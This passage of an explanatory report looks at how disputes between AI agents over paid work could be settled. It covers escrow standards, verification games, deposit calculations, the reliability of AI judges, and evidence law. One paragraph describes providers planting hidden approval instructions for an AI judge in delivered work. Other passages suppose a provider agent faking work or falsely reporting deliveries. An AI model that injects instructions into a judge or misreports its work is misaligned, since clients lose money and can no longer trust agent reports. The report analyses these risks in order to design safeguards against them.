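5. It requests the fee while the visa is pending, which fails. After the consulate grants the visa and all three nights are booked, it proves both facts and receives the €300 without the family's approval.

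If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass without such a proof, the family gets the €300 back.

The ratings come from an "expert", which could be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. Both sides choose the expert when they sign, and its verdict counts as the truth. The Airlock keeps the first rating because an agent that could keep asking for new ones would eventually get a favorable rating by chance. If an expert catches bad work 60% of the time, that work has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. An expert could also rate the Spanish, but the provider's proof would then show only that the expert had approved the pages.

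Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can also omit something important. If it requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, an agent can satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. Their guarantee also assumes that the contract's descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do. They have checked the mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but have not yet tested how often agents can find the proofs in time.

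In *TessPay*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) propose paying an agent based on evidence of what it did. The client's money goes into escrow, and the agent collects a "Proof of Task Execution", which can combine notarised web sessions, the agent's authorisation and hardware attestations. A smart contract lists the evidence each kind of job needs, such as a shop's order receipt. The escrow pays the agent if the evidence is valid and refunds the client if the evidence is invalid or doesn't arrive in time.

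The amount of evidence required depends on the size of the payment. Below $10, a simple receipt may be enough. Between $10 and $1,000, every job needs a notarised session and its own escrow. Above $1,000, the agent must add more notaries or a hardware attestation, and the system may hold the payment for a challenge period.

The $200 translation falls in the middle tier. The evidence could show that the agent sent 40 pages to a model and uploaded the replies, but Goenka and colleagues leave judging the quality of the output to future work. Price is also a poor guide to how much checking a job needs. Checking a $200 currency swap only means confirming that it happened, but a provider can carry out every step of a $200 translation and still produce something useless.

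### Verification games for work a computer can repeat

Some tasks have only one right answer. If the client orders a sales forecast and the agreement names the exact program and data, the right answer is whatever that program produces from that data. A judge could settle any dispute by running the program again. But every computer on a blockchain repeats every step, so long programs are far too expensive to run there.

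Truebit, the system described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), narrows a dispute until the judge has very little left to run. A "solver" does the work, and anyone who disagrees with the result can become a "challenger". For a program with a million steps, a simple version of the game works like this:

1. The two sides agree on the starting data but disagree on the result.
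2. The solver publishes a hash of the program's memory at step 500,000.
3. If the challenger computed the same hash, the disagreement must begin in the second half. Otherwise, it begins in the first.
4. They repeat this on the disputed half. After about 20 rounds, one step is left.
5. The judge runs that step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

*SafeComp* (2020) notes that the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion steps would take about 30 rounds. A cheating solver pays a penalty, and a challenger who raises a false alarm pays for the resulting computation. According to *BitVMX* (2024), the idea became popular through optimistic rollups, which make Ethereum cheaper to use by processing transactions elsewhere.

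In refereed delegation, a related method, the client gives the same job to several providers, and a referee resolves any differences in their answers. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest.

Truebit also needs only one honest checker, but someone has to do the checking. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) says that proving someone checked a correct result is an open problem. If solvers rarely cheat, checkers rarely earn anything and may stop looking. Truebit therefore plants wrong results at random and rewards people who find them. If checking costs $1 and one result in 100 is a planted error, the reward has to exceed $100. A client could test a translation reviewer the same way by slipping in pages with known mistakes.

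These games need both sides to get identical results from identical steps, so rounding differences in AI models are a problem here too. *Verde* (2025) fixes the order of the calculations so that different machines agree exactly. *TAO* (2025) tolerates small differences. It narrows the dispute to one operation in the model, then compares the difference with a theoretical limit or has a committee vote using limits measured in earlier runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also mentions replacing the usual arithmetic with whole numbers or similar formats, which slightly changes the model being checked. Any of these methods would settle the translation dispute only if the client had agreed to accept whatever a particular model wrote.

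### One evaluator with the last word

Work that no program can judge needs someone with authority to decide. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, sets up an escrow in which a single evaluator makes that decision. The client names the evaluator when it creates the job, and may name itself.

| State of the job | What has happened | Who can act next |
|---|---|---|
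| Open | The client has created the job | Client or provider can set the price; the client can pay into escrow or cancel |
| Funded | The escrow holds the $200 | Provider can submit work; evaluator can reject; anyone can trigger a refund after expiry |
| Submitted | The provider has submitted a reference to the work, such as a hash | Only the evaluator can approve or reject; anyone can trigger a refund after expiry |
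| Completed | The provider has the money, minus any fees | Nobody |
| Rejected | The client has its money back (if it had paid) | Nobody |
| Expired | The client has its money back | Nobody |

The client can't withdraw money from escrow on its own before the expiry time, which gives the provider some security while it works. The provider never decides whether the job is complete.

Payment is all or nothing, so if 38 pages are good and two are missing, the evaluator has to release the whole $200 or refund it all. The companies could instead create 40 jobs worth $5 each, but that would require many more transactions. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant suggested letting a rejected job return to the "Funded" state, so that the provider could fix a small fault or another provider could try.

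Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can "complete or reject arbitrarily". The draft has no appeal process, and recommends using reputation or deposits for valuable jobs. A rejection can include a hash of the evaluator's reasons, but this is optional, and the contract doesn't check whether the reasons make sense.

### When the evaluator is also a party

Participants in the *ERC-8183* discussion described two ways to abuse this power. In the first, the provider and the evaluator are the same person using two addresses. The client pays, the provider submits rubbish, and the evaluator approves it. The public record looks like that of any successful job, so a reputation system such as ERC-8004 would contain no sign of the client's loss.

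In the second case, the client is its own evaluator, which the draft explicitly allows. An honest provider delivers the translated pages, and the client rejects them, takes back its $200 and keeps the pages. The provider could guard against this by refusing jobs where the client is the evaluator. If a job has an outside evaluator, the provider could send the pages only to the evaluator, who would pass them to the client when approving payment.

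A contract can check that two addresses are different, but not that different people control them. One group in the discussion has built a test version that draws the evaluator at random from people who have put down a deposit. Larger deposits give a better chance of selection, and newcomers wait about 24 hours before they are eligible. This prevents the client from appointing itself as evaluator. A provider can still join the pool, and one that holds 10% of the deposits would evaluate about one in ten of its own jobs. The contract could redraw whenever it picked the provider's known address, but it would miss any address the provider had kept secret.

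Evaluators who decide badly can lose their deposits, but someone has to establish that the decision was bad. If only the evaluator has read the pages, a second judge has to read them too.

### What happens if nobody responds

ERC-8183 and the framework by Tomašev and colleagues have opposite rules for silence. Under ERC-8183, anyone can trigger a refund to the client if the evaluator hasn't decided by the expiry time, so a provider who submitted the work can go unpaid because the evaluator's server crashed.

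Tomašev and colleagues assume that the work succeeded unless the client challenges it. Their proposal goes through these steps:

1. The provider puts a deposit into escrow before starting.
2. After delivery, a dispute period begins.
3. If the client raises no challenge, the provider gets its payment and its deposit back.
4. To challenge, the client must put down a matching deposit.
5. If an automatic check can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it.
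6. The contract follows the ruling, and can take the provider's deposit if it loses.

If the client finds a serious error after the dispute period, it can't recover the payment through this process, but the provider's reputation score still falls. The framework includes other protections for the provider, such as compensation if the client cancels. It is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues don't report testing it.

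| Design | The provider delivers and nobody responds | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | The client gets a refund at expiry | Provider |
| Intelligent AI Delegation | The provider gets paid after the dispute period | Client |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | The provider gets paid if it proves the goal in time | Provider, if it can't find a proof |
| TessPay | The provider gets paid if its evidence passes | Provider, if a notary or other witness fails |

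The rules in the first two rows can work together. An ERC-8183 evaluator can be a smart contract, so the companies could use one that approves the work 24 hours after delivery unless the client objects and puts down a deposit. The job would have to expire well after those 24 hours, or the client could wait for it to expire and trigger a refund before the contract approves the work.

### Subcontractors

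The provider may pass part of the job to another agent. Suppose it pays a specialist $50 to translate ten pages of safety warnings, and the specialist makes mistakes. The client has no contract with the specialist and may not know it exists.

Tomašev and colleagues assign responsibility according to the contracts. The client holds the provider liable for the whole job, and the provider seeks compensation from the specialist. The provider must check the specialist's pages and pass the signed attestations to the client with the finished work. The client then checks the provider's pages and whether the provider properly checked the specialist's. This requires the client to trust the provider's checking, which a third party could certify.

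In a long chain of delegation, the company at the top can't keep track of every agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask for fresh authority. If the provider is a firebreak, the client needs to pursue only the provider, however many agents worked on the pages.

The provider in the middle can still lose money. If the bad warnings cost it the full $200, getting back the specialist's $50 leaves it $150 short, so it may want the specialist to put down a deposit. It also needs a longer dispute period with the specialist than the client has with it. Suppose both periods last 24 hours, the specialist delivers at noon and the provider delivers at 17:00. If the client complains at 16:00 the next day, the provider is four hours too late to challenge the specialist. The two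 contracts should also use the same acceptance test for those ten pages, or the provider may have to accept work that the client can reject.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit discourages bad work only if the judge can recognise it. Suppose the job pays $200 and honest work costs the provider $120, while faking it costs $10. The provider puts down a deposit *S*, and loses both the pay and the deposit if the judge rejects the work. Let *p* be the probability that bad work leads to a rejection, and *q* the probability that good work does. The expected profits are

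honest: 80 − *q*(200 + *S*)

fake: 190 − *p*(200 + *S*)

Honest work therefore pays better when

(*p* − *q*)(200 + *S*) > 110.

The required deposit depends on the gap between *p* and *q*. Suppose the companies send a random half of all deliveries to a judge who rejects 60% of bad work and 10% of good work. Then *p* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.05. If they instead send every delivery to a harsher judge who rejects 60% of bad work and 35% of good work, *p* = 0.60 and *q* = 0.35. The gap is 0.25 in both cases, so the required deposit is the same.

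| | *p* = 0.30, *q* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.60, *q* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest profit, no deposit | $70 | $10 |
| Faker's profit, no deposit | $130 | $70 |
| Deposit needed to make honesty pay better | Above $240 | Above $240 |
| Honest profit with a $240 deposit | $58 | −$74 |
| Faker's profit with a $240 deposit | $58 | −$74 |

With the first arrangement, a deposit just above $240 makes honest work the better choice and leaves an honest provider with a profit of about $58. With the second, the same deposit makes both honest and fake work lose money. A sensible provider would refuse the job unless the client raised the pay above $274 to compensate for the judge's mistakes and set the deposit so that pay and deposit totaled just over $440.

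Honest work at $200 is both profitable and better than faking only if 200 + *S* is more than 110/(*p* − *q*) and less than 80/*q*. Both conditions can hold only if *p* is more than about 2.4 times *q*. If the judge rejects good and bad work equally often, *p* − *q* is zero and no deposit is large enough.

The client's deposit discourages false complaints. Suppose the client must deposit $240 to challenge the work. It loses the deposit if the judge sides with the provider, and otherwise gets back both the deposit and the $200 it paid. If the judge rejects 60% of bad work and 10% of good work, the client gains an average of $24 by challenging bad work and loses an average of $196 by challenging good work. But a client who can't afford the deposit can't challenge the work.

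It also matters who receives a lost deposit. If the client receives it and is also the evaluator, the client can reject good work, get its $200 back, and collect another $240. The deposit then gives the client more reason to cheat. The money could instead go to a neutral fund or pay for the judge, as long as the judge doesn't earn more by rejecting work.

### How reliable AI judges are

An AI judge is cheap enough for a $200 job, so the deposit calculation depends on how often the judge is right. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. They asked each model every question three times, took the majority answer, and compared it with the official ruling.

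| Model | Agreed with the ruling | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These figures measure agreement with a vote, and the vote may have been wrong. The researchers told the models to search only for information from before the vote, but that instruction may not have kept out all later information. They also didn't report how often a program would match the vote by always giving the more common answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better.

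As a rough illustration, suppose a judge read every delivery and the agreement rates were its true accuracy on both good and bad work. At 89.6% accuracy, honest translation would earn about $59, more than faking, even without a deposit. At 71.4%, the provider would have to deposit more than $57 to make honest work more profitable than faking, and the honest profit would fall to about $7. Judging a translation may be easier or harder than judging a disputed bet, so the companies should test a judge on pages they already know to be good or bad.

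Several AI judges may be better than one, but only if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. ThoughtProof, a company that builds AI evaluators, reported a small test in the *ERC-8183* discussion using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat. The models disagreed on one of 50 clear cases and 10 of 50 borderline ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were almost equally strict, so the company counted only two levels of strictness among the three. ThoughtProof wrote the borderline cases itself, and agreement among the models doesn't show that they were right.

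A provider can also try to influence the judge. Tomašev and colleagues list attacks in which a provider hides instructions to an AI judge in its work, such as a line in a product page telling the judge to approve the page. Ciliberto and colleagues give a subtler example, a description of a poor hotel written to impress the judge. They suggest testing judges on deliberately misleading cases, deciding beforehand what evidence the judge will see, and limiting repeat attempts. They add that these measures still need testing.

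Operators already use AI evaluators. One participant in the same discussion had run an off-chain marketplace with one since December 2025. The evaluator needed many revisions before it was reliable for research and creative work. The marketplace also had to screen providers by a trust score, because open tasks quickly attracted low-effort submissions.

### Votes by token holders

Polymarket leaves contested questions to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically $750. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of 2 hours to 2 days. A challenger puts down an equal deposit, and the question can go to a vote that takes another 48 to 96 hours. Voters commit to their choices secretly before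 revealing them, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%. This low rate supports assuming that work succeeded unless someone disputes it, although some wrong answers may go unchallenged. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned answers proposed too early.

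A few large token holders can manipulate the vote even when many people take part. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that the five largest UMA accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a result. Voters also earn the most by agreeing with the majority, whether or not it is right. This encourages correct votes when the truth is obvious, because voters expect each other to choose it. If they expect a few large holders to back a false answer, they may earn more by joining them. Kleros, which draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, also pays jurors for agreeing with the majority.

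Liu and colleagues describe a market with about $7 million in trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April 2025. Ukraine had not agreed, but somebody proposed "Yes" early, someone else challenged it, and UMA's vote confirmed "Yes". That vote was final, with no independent check. Liu and colleagues also compared the money at stake in 3,029 challenged markets with the voters' deposits, and found 24 in which an attacker could have gained more from a false result than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. UMA relies partly on the fear that a corrupt vote would make its tokens less valuable, but that loss doesn't grow with what an attacker stands to gain from a particular market.

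Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who puts down a deposit can appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could take tokens from dishonest voters to compensate users. In their simulations, voter rewards of up to about $480 were enough for 99% of the markets that the voters' deposits could secure, even when checking the evidence cost each voter $4 on average.

UMA would suit the translation dispute badly. Its usual $750 deposit is almost four times the price of the job, and perhaps few of its voters read Spanish. The improved version also assumes that every question has a right answer that voters can find. Liu and colleagues accept that punishing "wrong" votes makes little sense when the terms allow several readings. Two competent readers may honestly disagree about whether a page sounds natural, and one of them would lose money for it.

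## What will a court, an arbitrator or a payment network accept as proof?

If the two companies never chose an evaluator, or one of them won't accept the result, the provider can take its claim for $200 to a court or an arbitrator. If the client has already paid by card, it can ask its bank to reverse the charge. Whoever hears the case must decide whether each record is authentic, meaning it is what the party producing it says it is, and whether its contents are reliable. They must also decide who is responsible for what an agent said or did.

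A log can be authentic but wrong. If the provider's agent told the client that all 40 pages had arrived when two had failed, the provider may be responsible for that false statement even though nobody at the company wrote it.

### Showing that a record is authentic

American courts used to require a live witness to authenticate many computer records. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) describes the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, in which prosecutors offered an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page. The judge would admit it only if someone from the archive in San Francisco came to Maryland to testify.

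Since December 2017, two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a written certificate replace this witness:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified person certifies how the system works and that it produces accurate results.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers copied data. A qualified person usually certifies that the copy has the same hash as the original.

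In the translation dispute, an engineer at the company that hosts the client's inbox could certify its upload log under Rule 902(13). A technician could certify under Rule 902(14) that the 40 files before the court match those on the provider's server. The other side must get notice of these certifications and a fair chance to object.

According to the drafters' notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a certificate can show that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the other side can still argue that its figures are wrong. The certificate must also contain the information a witness would have had to give in court, so a statement that the hash chain verified would probably not be enough without an explanation of how the system made the entries.

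The client might instead claim that the provider used AI to forge its log. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft rule for such claims. The committee is holding the rule in reserve because courts have seen few of these claims. Under the draft, the client would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the log was fabricated. The provider would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic. A close reading of the log may not give the client that evidence, since the best reader in the experiment by Dai and colleagues missed half of the altered logs.

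### When a court may rely on the contents

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that it is true. American courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The rule covers statements by a person, so a time that a server records automatically isn't hearsay, as *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* explains. If an employee writes "we only got 38" in an email, that statement is hearsay if the client offers it to prove the number.

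The most useful hearsay exception here is Rule 803(6), for business records, which Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence* reproduces. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time it happened. The business must make and keep such records as a regular practice, and a witness or certificate must confirm all this. The other side can keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

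A document that a business prepares for a lawsuit is unlikely to qualify as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident as one, because its main use was in litigation. The provider is therefore better off relying on the log it keeps for every job than on an account that its agent wrote after the client complained.

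Even a genuine business record may cover only part of what a party wants to prove. In *United States v. Browne*, prosecutors offered Facebook chats as Facebook's business records. An appeals court accepted the accounts, dates and times as business records, but not the messages, because Facebook didn't check or rely on what its users wrote. The prosecutors also had to link the account, in the name "Billy Button", to the defendant. The inbox host's records could similarly show that a certain account uploaded a file called "page 12" at 16:51. They wouldn't prove that a message inside the file was true, and the provider might still have to show that the account was its own.

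The client has to prove that two pages did not arrive. Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that an event didn't happen, if the business regularly recorded events of that kind. The inbox host's log could be used this way if it recorded every upload.

### Statements that an AI wrote

The sentence "all 40 pages uploaded" in an agent's summary doesn't fit these rules well. It may not be hearsay, because no person wrote it, but it isn't a simple reading like a timestamp either. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, considers this a gap. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he observes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, so that judges could use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit.

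The federal committee that drafts the evidence rules reasoned that cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Its proposed Rule 707 would instead apply the tests for expert witnesses to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output from a person would count as expert opinion. The party would have to show that the output was helpful, was based on sufficient data and came from reliable methods, reliably applied.

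The proposal has stalled. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 to February 2026 | The public could comment on the rule |
| May 2026 | The drafting committee reviewed the comments |
| June 2026 | The committee above it sent the rule back for more study |

Critics told the committee that the term "machine-generated evidence" was so broad that it could cover location data and security footage that courts already admit. Others worried about the cost of experts, and the Department of Justice thought the existing expert rule was sufficient. Furman reports that the committee has since narrowed the text to artificial intelligence and would normally require an expert to explain the system, though convincing validation tests might suffice in exceptional cases. The committee planned to consult technology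 experts in the autumn. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date the rule could take effect more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

If the revised rule took effect, it would matter most for evidence about the quality of the translation. An AI judge's verdict that the Spanish reads badly is the kind of opinion an expert would give, so the client would have to show that the AI judge was reliable. An upload log written by ordinary code would probably fall outside the rule.

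### What EU law presumes about ledgers

EU law gives some records an advantage as evidence. Regulation 2024/1183, which amended the EU's rules on electronic signatures and similar services, created a category called the qualified electronic ledger. One or more supervised companies, known as qualified trust service providers, must run such a ledger. It must establish where its entries came from, keep them in a unique order and make any later change immediately detectable.

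A court must presume that the entries in such a ledger are intact and in the right chronological order. If the provider logged its delivery there, the client would need evidence to dispute either point. The presumption doesn't cover whether the entry is true, whether the provider logged everything, or whether the Spanish is good. An ordinary blockchain doesn't get the presumption, but a court can't reject its entries solely because they are electronic or because the ledger isn't qualified.

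An older part of the same rules would help the provider more. If the provider sent the pages through a qualified electronic registered delivery service, the court would presume that the identified sender sent them, the identified recipient received them, and the recorded times were accurate. Those presumptions cover most of the two companies' dispute. The client could still try to rebut them or complain about quality.

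### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also requires logs, but for safety supervision rather than for settling commercial disputes. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. Separate articles require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

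The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to Zhao, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that translates product pages would normally be in neither group.

Article 12 doesn't require signatures, hash chains or an outside copy of the log. Zhao also points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough, because a company can often sue for breach of contract years later.

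### A warning from the Post Office

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts trust a central record that one side controls. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters ran many of these branches under contract and had to cover losses for which the Post Office held them responsible. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from them. British courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

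Lee Castleton's case was a civil dispute about a debt, like the one over the translations. He blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £26,000 and had no lawyer at the trial. In 2007, the High Court found that Horizon had worked properly and ordered him to pay the shortfall. The Post Office's legal costs came to about £321,000, and Castleton went bankrupt.

In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters sued together, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

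A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it would have preserved the false figures that the bugs produced, and the transactions that Fujitsu staff added could have been valid new entries. The subpostmasters needed an independent record of their branches' transactions and access to the fault reports that the Post Office and Fujitsu held. A provider that works through a marketplace that keeps its own central log should ask for both before relying on that log.

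In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, anyone using computer records in a criminal case also had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, which left the presumption. This made the subpostmasters' position worse because a defendant has to find evidence of a fault, and the company running the computer usually has the records that would show one.

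Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, but Parliament had not replaced it by the end of that year. The review covered only criminal cases, and a reform limited to those would not change how a civil court treats a $200 claim.

### Who answers for what an agent says

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on whether a company is liable for its chatbot's statements. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

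Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and produced a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

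Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result in a case about a business-information website. The website's software had wrongly reported that the authorities were going to strike a company off the register for lack of assets. The court held the operator responsible even though no employee had written the notice.

Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, and neither concerned an agent that made a deal. They suggest that if the provider's agent wrongly reported 40 deliveries and the client paid because of that report, the provider couldn't simply blame the agent. The rulings don't make the agent's report good evidence that the pages arrived.

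When programs make contracts with each other, a court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused two programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs did only what their code determined. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers can't predict each decision.

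American statutes already allow electronic agents to form contracts without a person reviewing them. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* cautions that courts developed many of the relevant doctrines for human buyers. It also says that no binding authority decides whether an agent accepts a website's posted terms for its owner just by buying there. Some sellers address this in their own terms. Target's, for example, treat an agent's choices as the customer's, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

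### What payment records prove

Payment companies have concentrated on showing that a buyer authorised its agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed records called mandates. The Legal Context Protocol's *AP2* describes three:

- **Cart mandate.** The buyer is present and signs the exact purchase. The merchant signs too, guaranteeing to fulfil the order and setting the refund conditions.
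- **Intent mandate.** The buyer isn't present, and signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, a type of seller and an expiry date.
- **Payment mandate.** This goes to the payment network and the buyer's bank, and tells them that an agent was involved.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced in March 2026, links the buyer's identity and instructions to the agent's action in one signed record. Each company sees only the parts it needs. For example, a merchant can check the order without seeing everything the buyer told the agent.

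If the client's operator signed an intent mandate for up to $250 of translation work, the provider could use it to show that the $200 order was within the limit. But the mandate couldn't show whether the provider delivered 40 pages, 38 or none, because the operator signed it before the translation began.

Card networks treat a cardholder's claim that a charge was unauthorised as a separate dispute from a claim that the service never arrived or wasn't as described. A mandate answers only the first claim. To answer the others, the provider needs evidence of delivery, such as the client's signed receipt or the inbox host's log, and perhaps evidence of quality. *ADRP* (2026), a draft procedure for disputes between agents, makes the same distinction. It lets software decide whether the agent took the required actions, but uses acceptance criteria fixed in advance to settle whether those actions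 satisfied the buyer, with arbitration as a fallback.

Records may not settle whether a purchase was authorised. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the customer's account, the agent's developer has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

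Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records and in a signed statement of the task's limits. The retailer would check those limits before taking payment. AP2 provides some of this, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. In the translation job, the same number could appear in the order, the payment record and the inbox host's upload log, so the provider couldn't present last month's delivery as this month's.

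### The Legal Context Protocol

Payment records also tend to leave out the terms of the deal. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private arbitrations, and the technology company Integra Ledger launched an open standard to record them. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how it works:

1. Before committing, the buyer's agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a hash that the seller has quoted.
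2. If the agent accepts, the system records that hash with the payment.
3. Each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side can hash its copy and compare the result with the recorded hash.

The seller posts a link to the terms at a standard address on its website, so any agent can find them. The parties can choose among the protocol's four levels according to what is at stake.

| Level | What it adds | What it still leaves open |
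|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational | The buyer's agent can find the terms | Which version applied at the time |
| 2. Provable | A hash identifies the exact terms | Whether the buyer expressly agreed to them |
| 3. Signed | The buyer's key signs the hash | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4. Integrated | The terms name a way to resolve disputes, a jurisdiction and contacts | Whether the seller did the work |

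A buyer can limit its agent's authority with a written policy. In the Legal Context Protocol's sample transaction, an agent may sign commitments below $10,000, and a proposed commitment of $25,000 goes to a person for approval. Under that policy, the client's agent could accept the $200 translation order without a person's approval.

The Legal Context Protocol's Level 4 package contains the terms, the signed acceptance, the dispute process and contact details, but no record of delivery. The protocol's appendix calls the package "the complete evidentiary record that institutional dispute resolution requires", but it is complete at most for a dispute about the terms. The AAA describes the protocol more carefully, saying that it "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only proves what the agreement was.

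The appendix also overstates the legal effect of "advanced" electronic signatures in the EU. It gives them a presumption, but EU rules give the same legal effect as handwriting only to "qualified" signatures, which meet stricter requirements. A company could use a qualified electronic seal, the equivalent for organisations, on its agent's records. A court would then presume that the sealed data was intact and came from that company.

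Level 4 could send the dispute to arbitration. Arbitrators generally don't have to follow courtroom rules of evidence, so they can usually consider an agent's log without first ruling on whether it is hearsay, and then decide how much weight to give it. Their awards are also often easier to enforce abroad than court judgments because of an international treaty, the New York Convention. But the arbitrator's power comes from the agreement, so a client that denies its agent had authority to accept the arbitration clause may have to argue that point first.

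### What each side would bring

The table applies to a case in which the agents signed the order, the client paid through an AP2 mandate and an outside company hosts the inbox.

| Evidence | Who would use it | What it helps to prove | How the other side could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed order and hash of the terms | Both | 40 pages for $200, due at 17:00 | The parties understood "page" differently |
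| Client's intent mandate | Provider | The client allowed its agent to spend $200 | It was signed before any work began |
| Provider's harness log | Provider, or the client if it contains an admission | What the provider's software recorded at 16:52 | The provider wrote it and had a reason to claim 40 |
| Inbox host's certified upload log | Whichever side it favours | Which files arrived, and when | The host's system had a fault |
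| Client's signed receipt | Provider | The client acknowledged these files | Someone stole the key |
| Client agent's count at 17:06 | Client | The client's software found 38 pages | The agent miscounted or opened the inbox late |
| Report by a Spanish translator | Either | Whether the pages met the agreed standard | A second translator disagrees |

The inbox host's log would be the strongest evidence of how many pages arrived. If it shows only 38, certifying the provider's own log as authentic wouldn't explain the two missing files.

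If only the two agents' logs exist, the result may depend on who has the money. In an ordinary civil case, the side making the claim must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. A provider suing for unpaid work would have to prove delivery, and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. If the client had already paid and was suing for a refund, it would usually have to prove that the pages were missing. Neither side is likely to hire an expert over $200, so a small-claims tribunal or the card network's own process will often be the only affordable way to settle the dispute.
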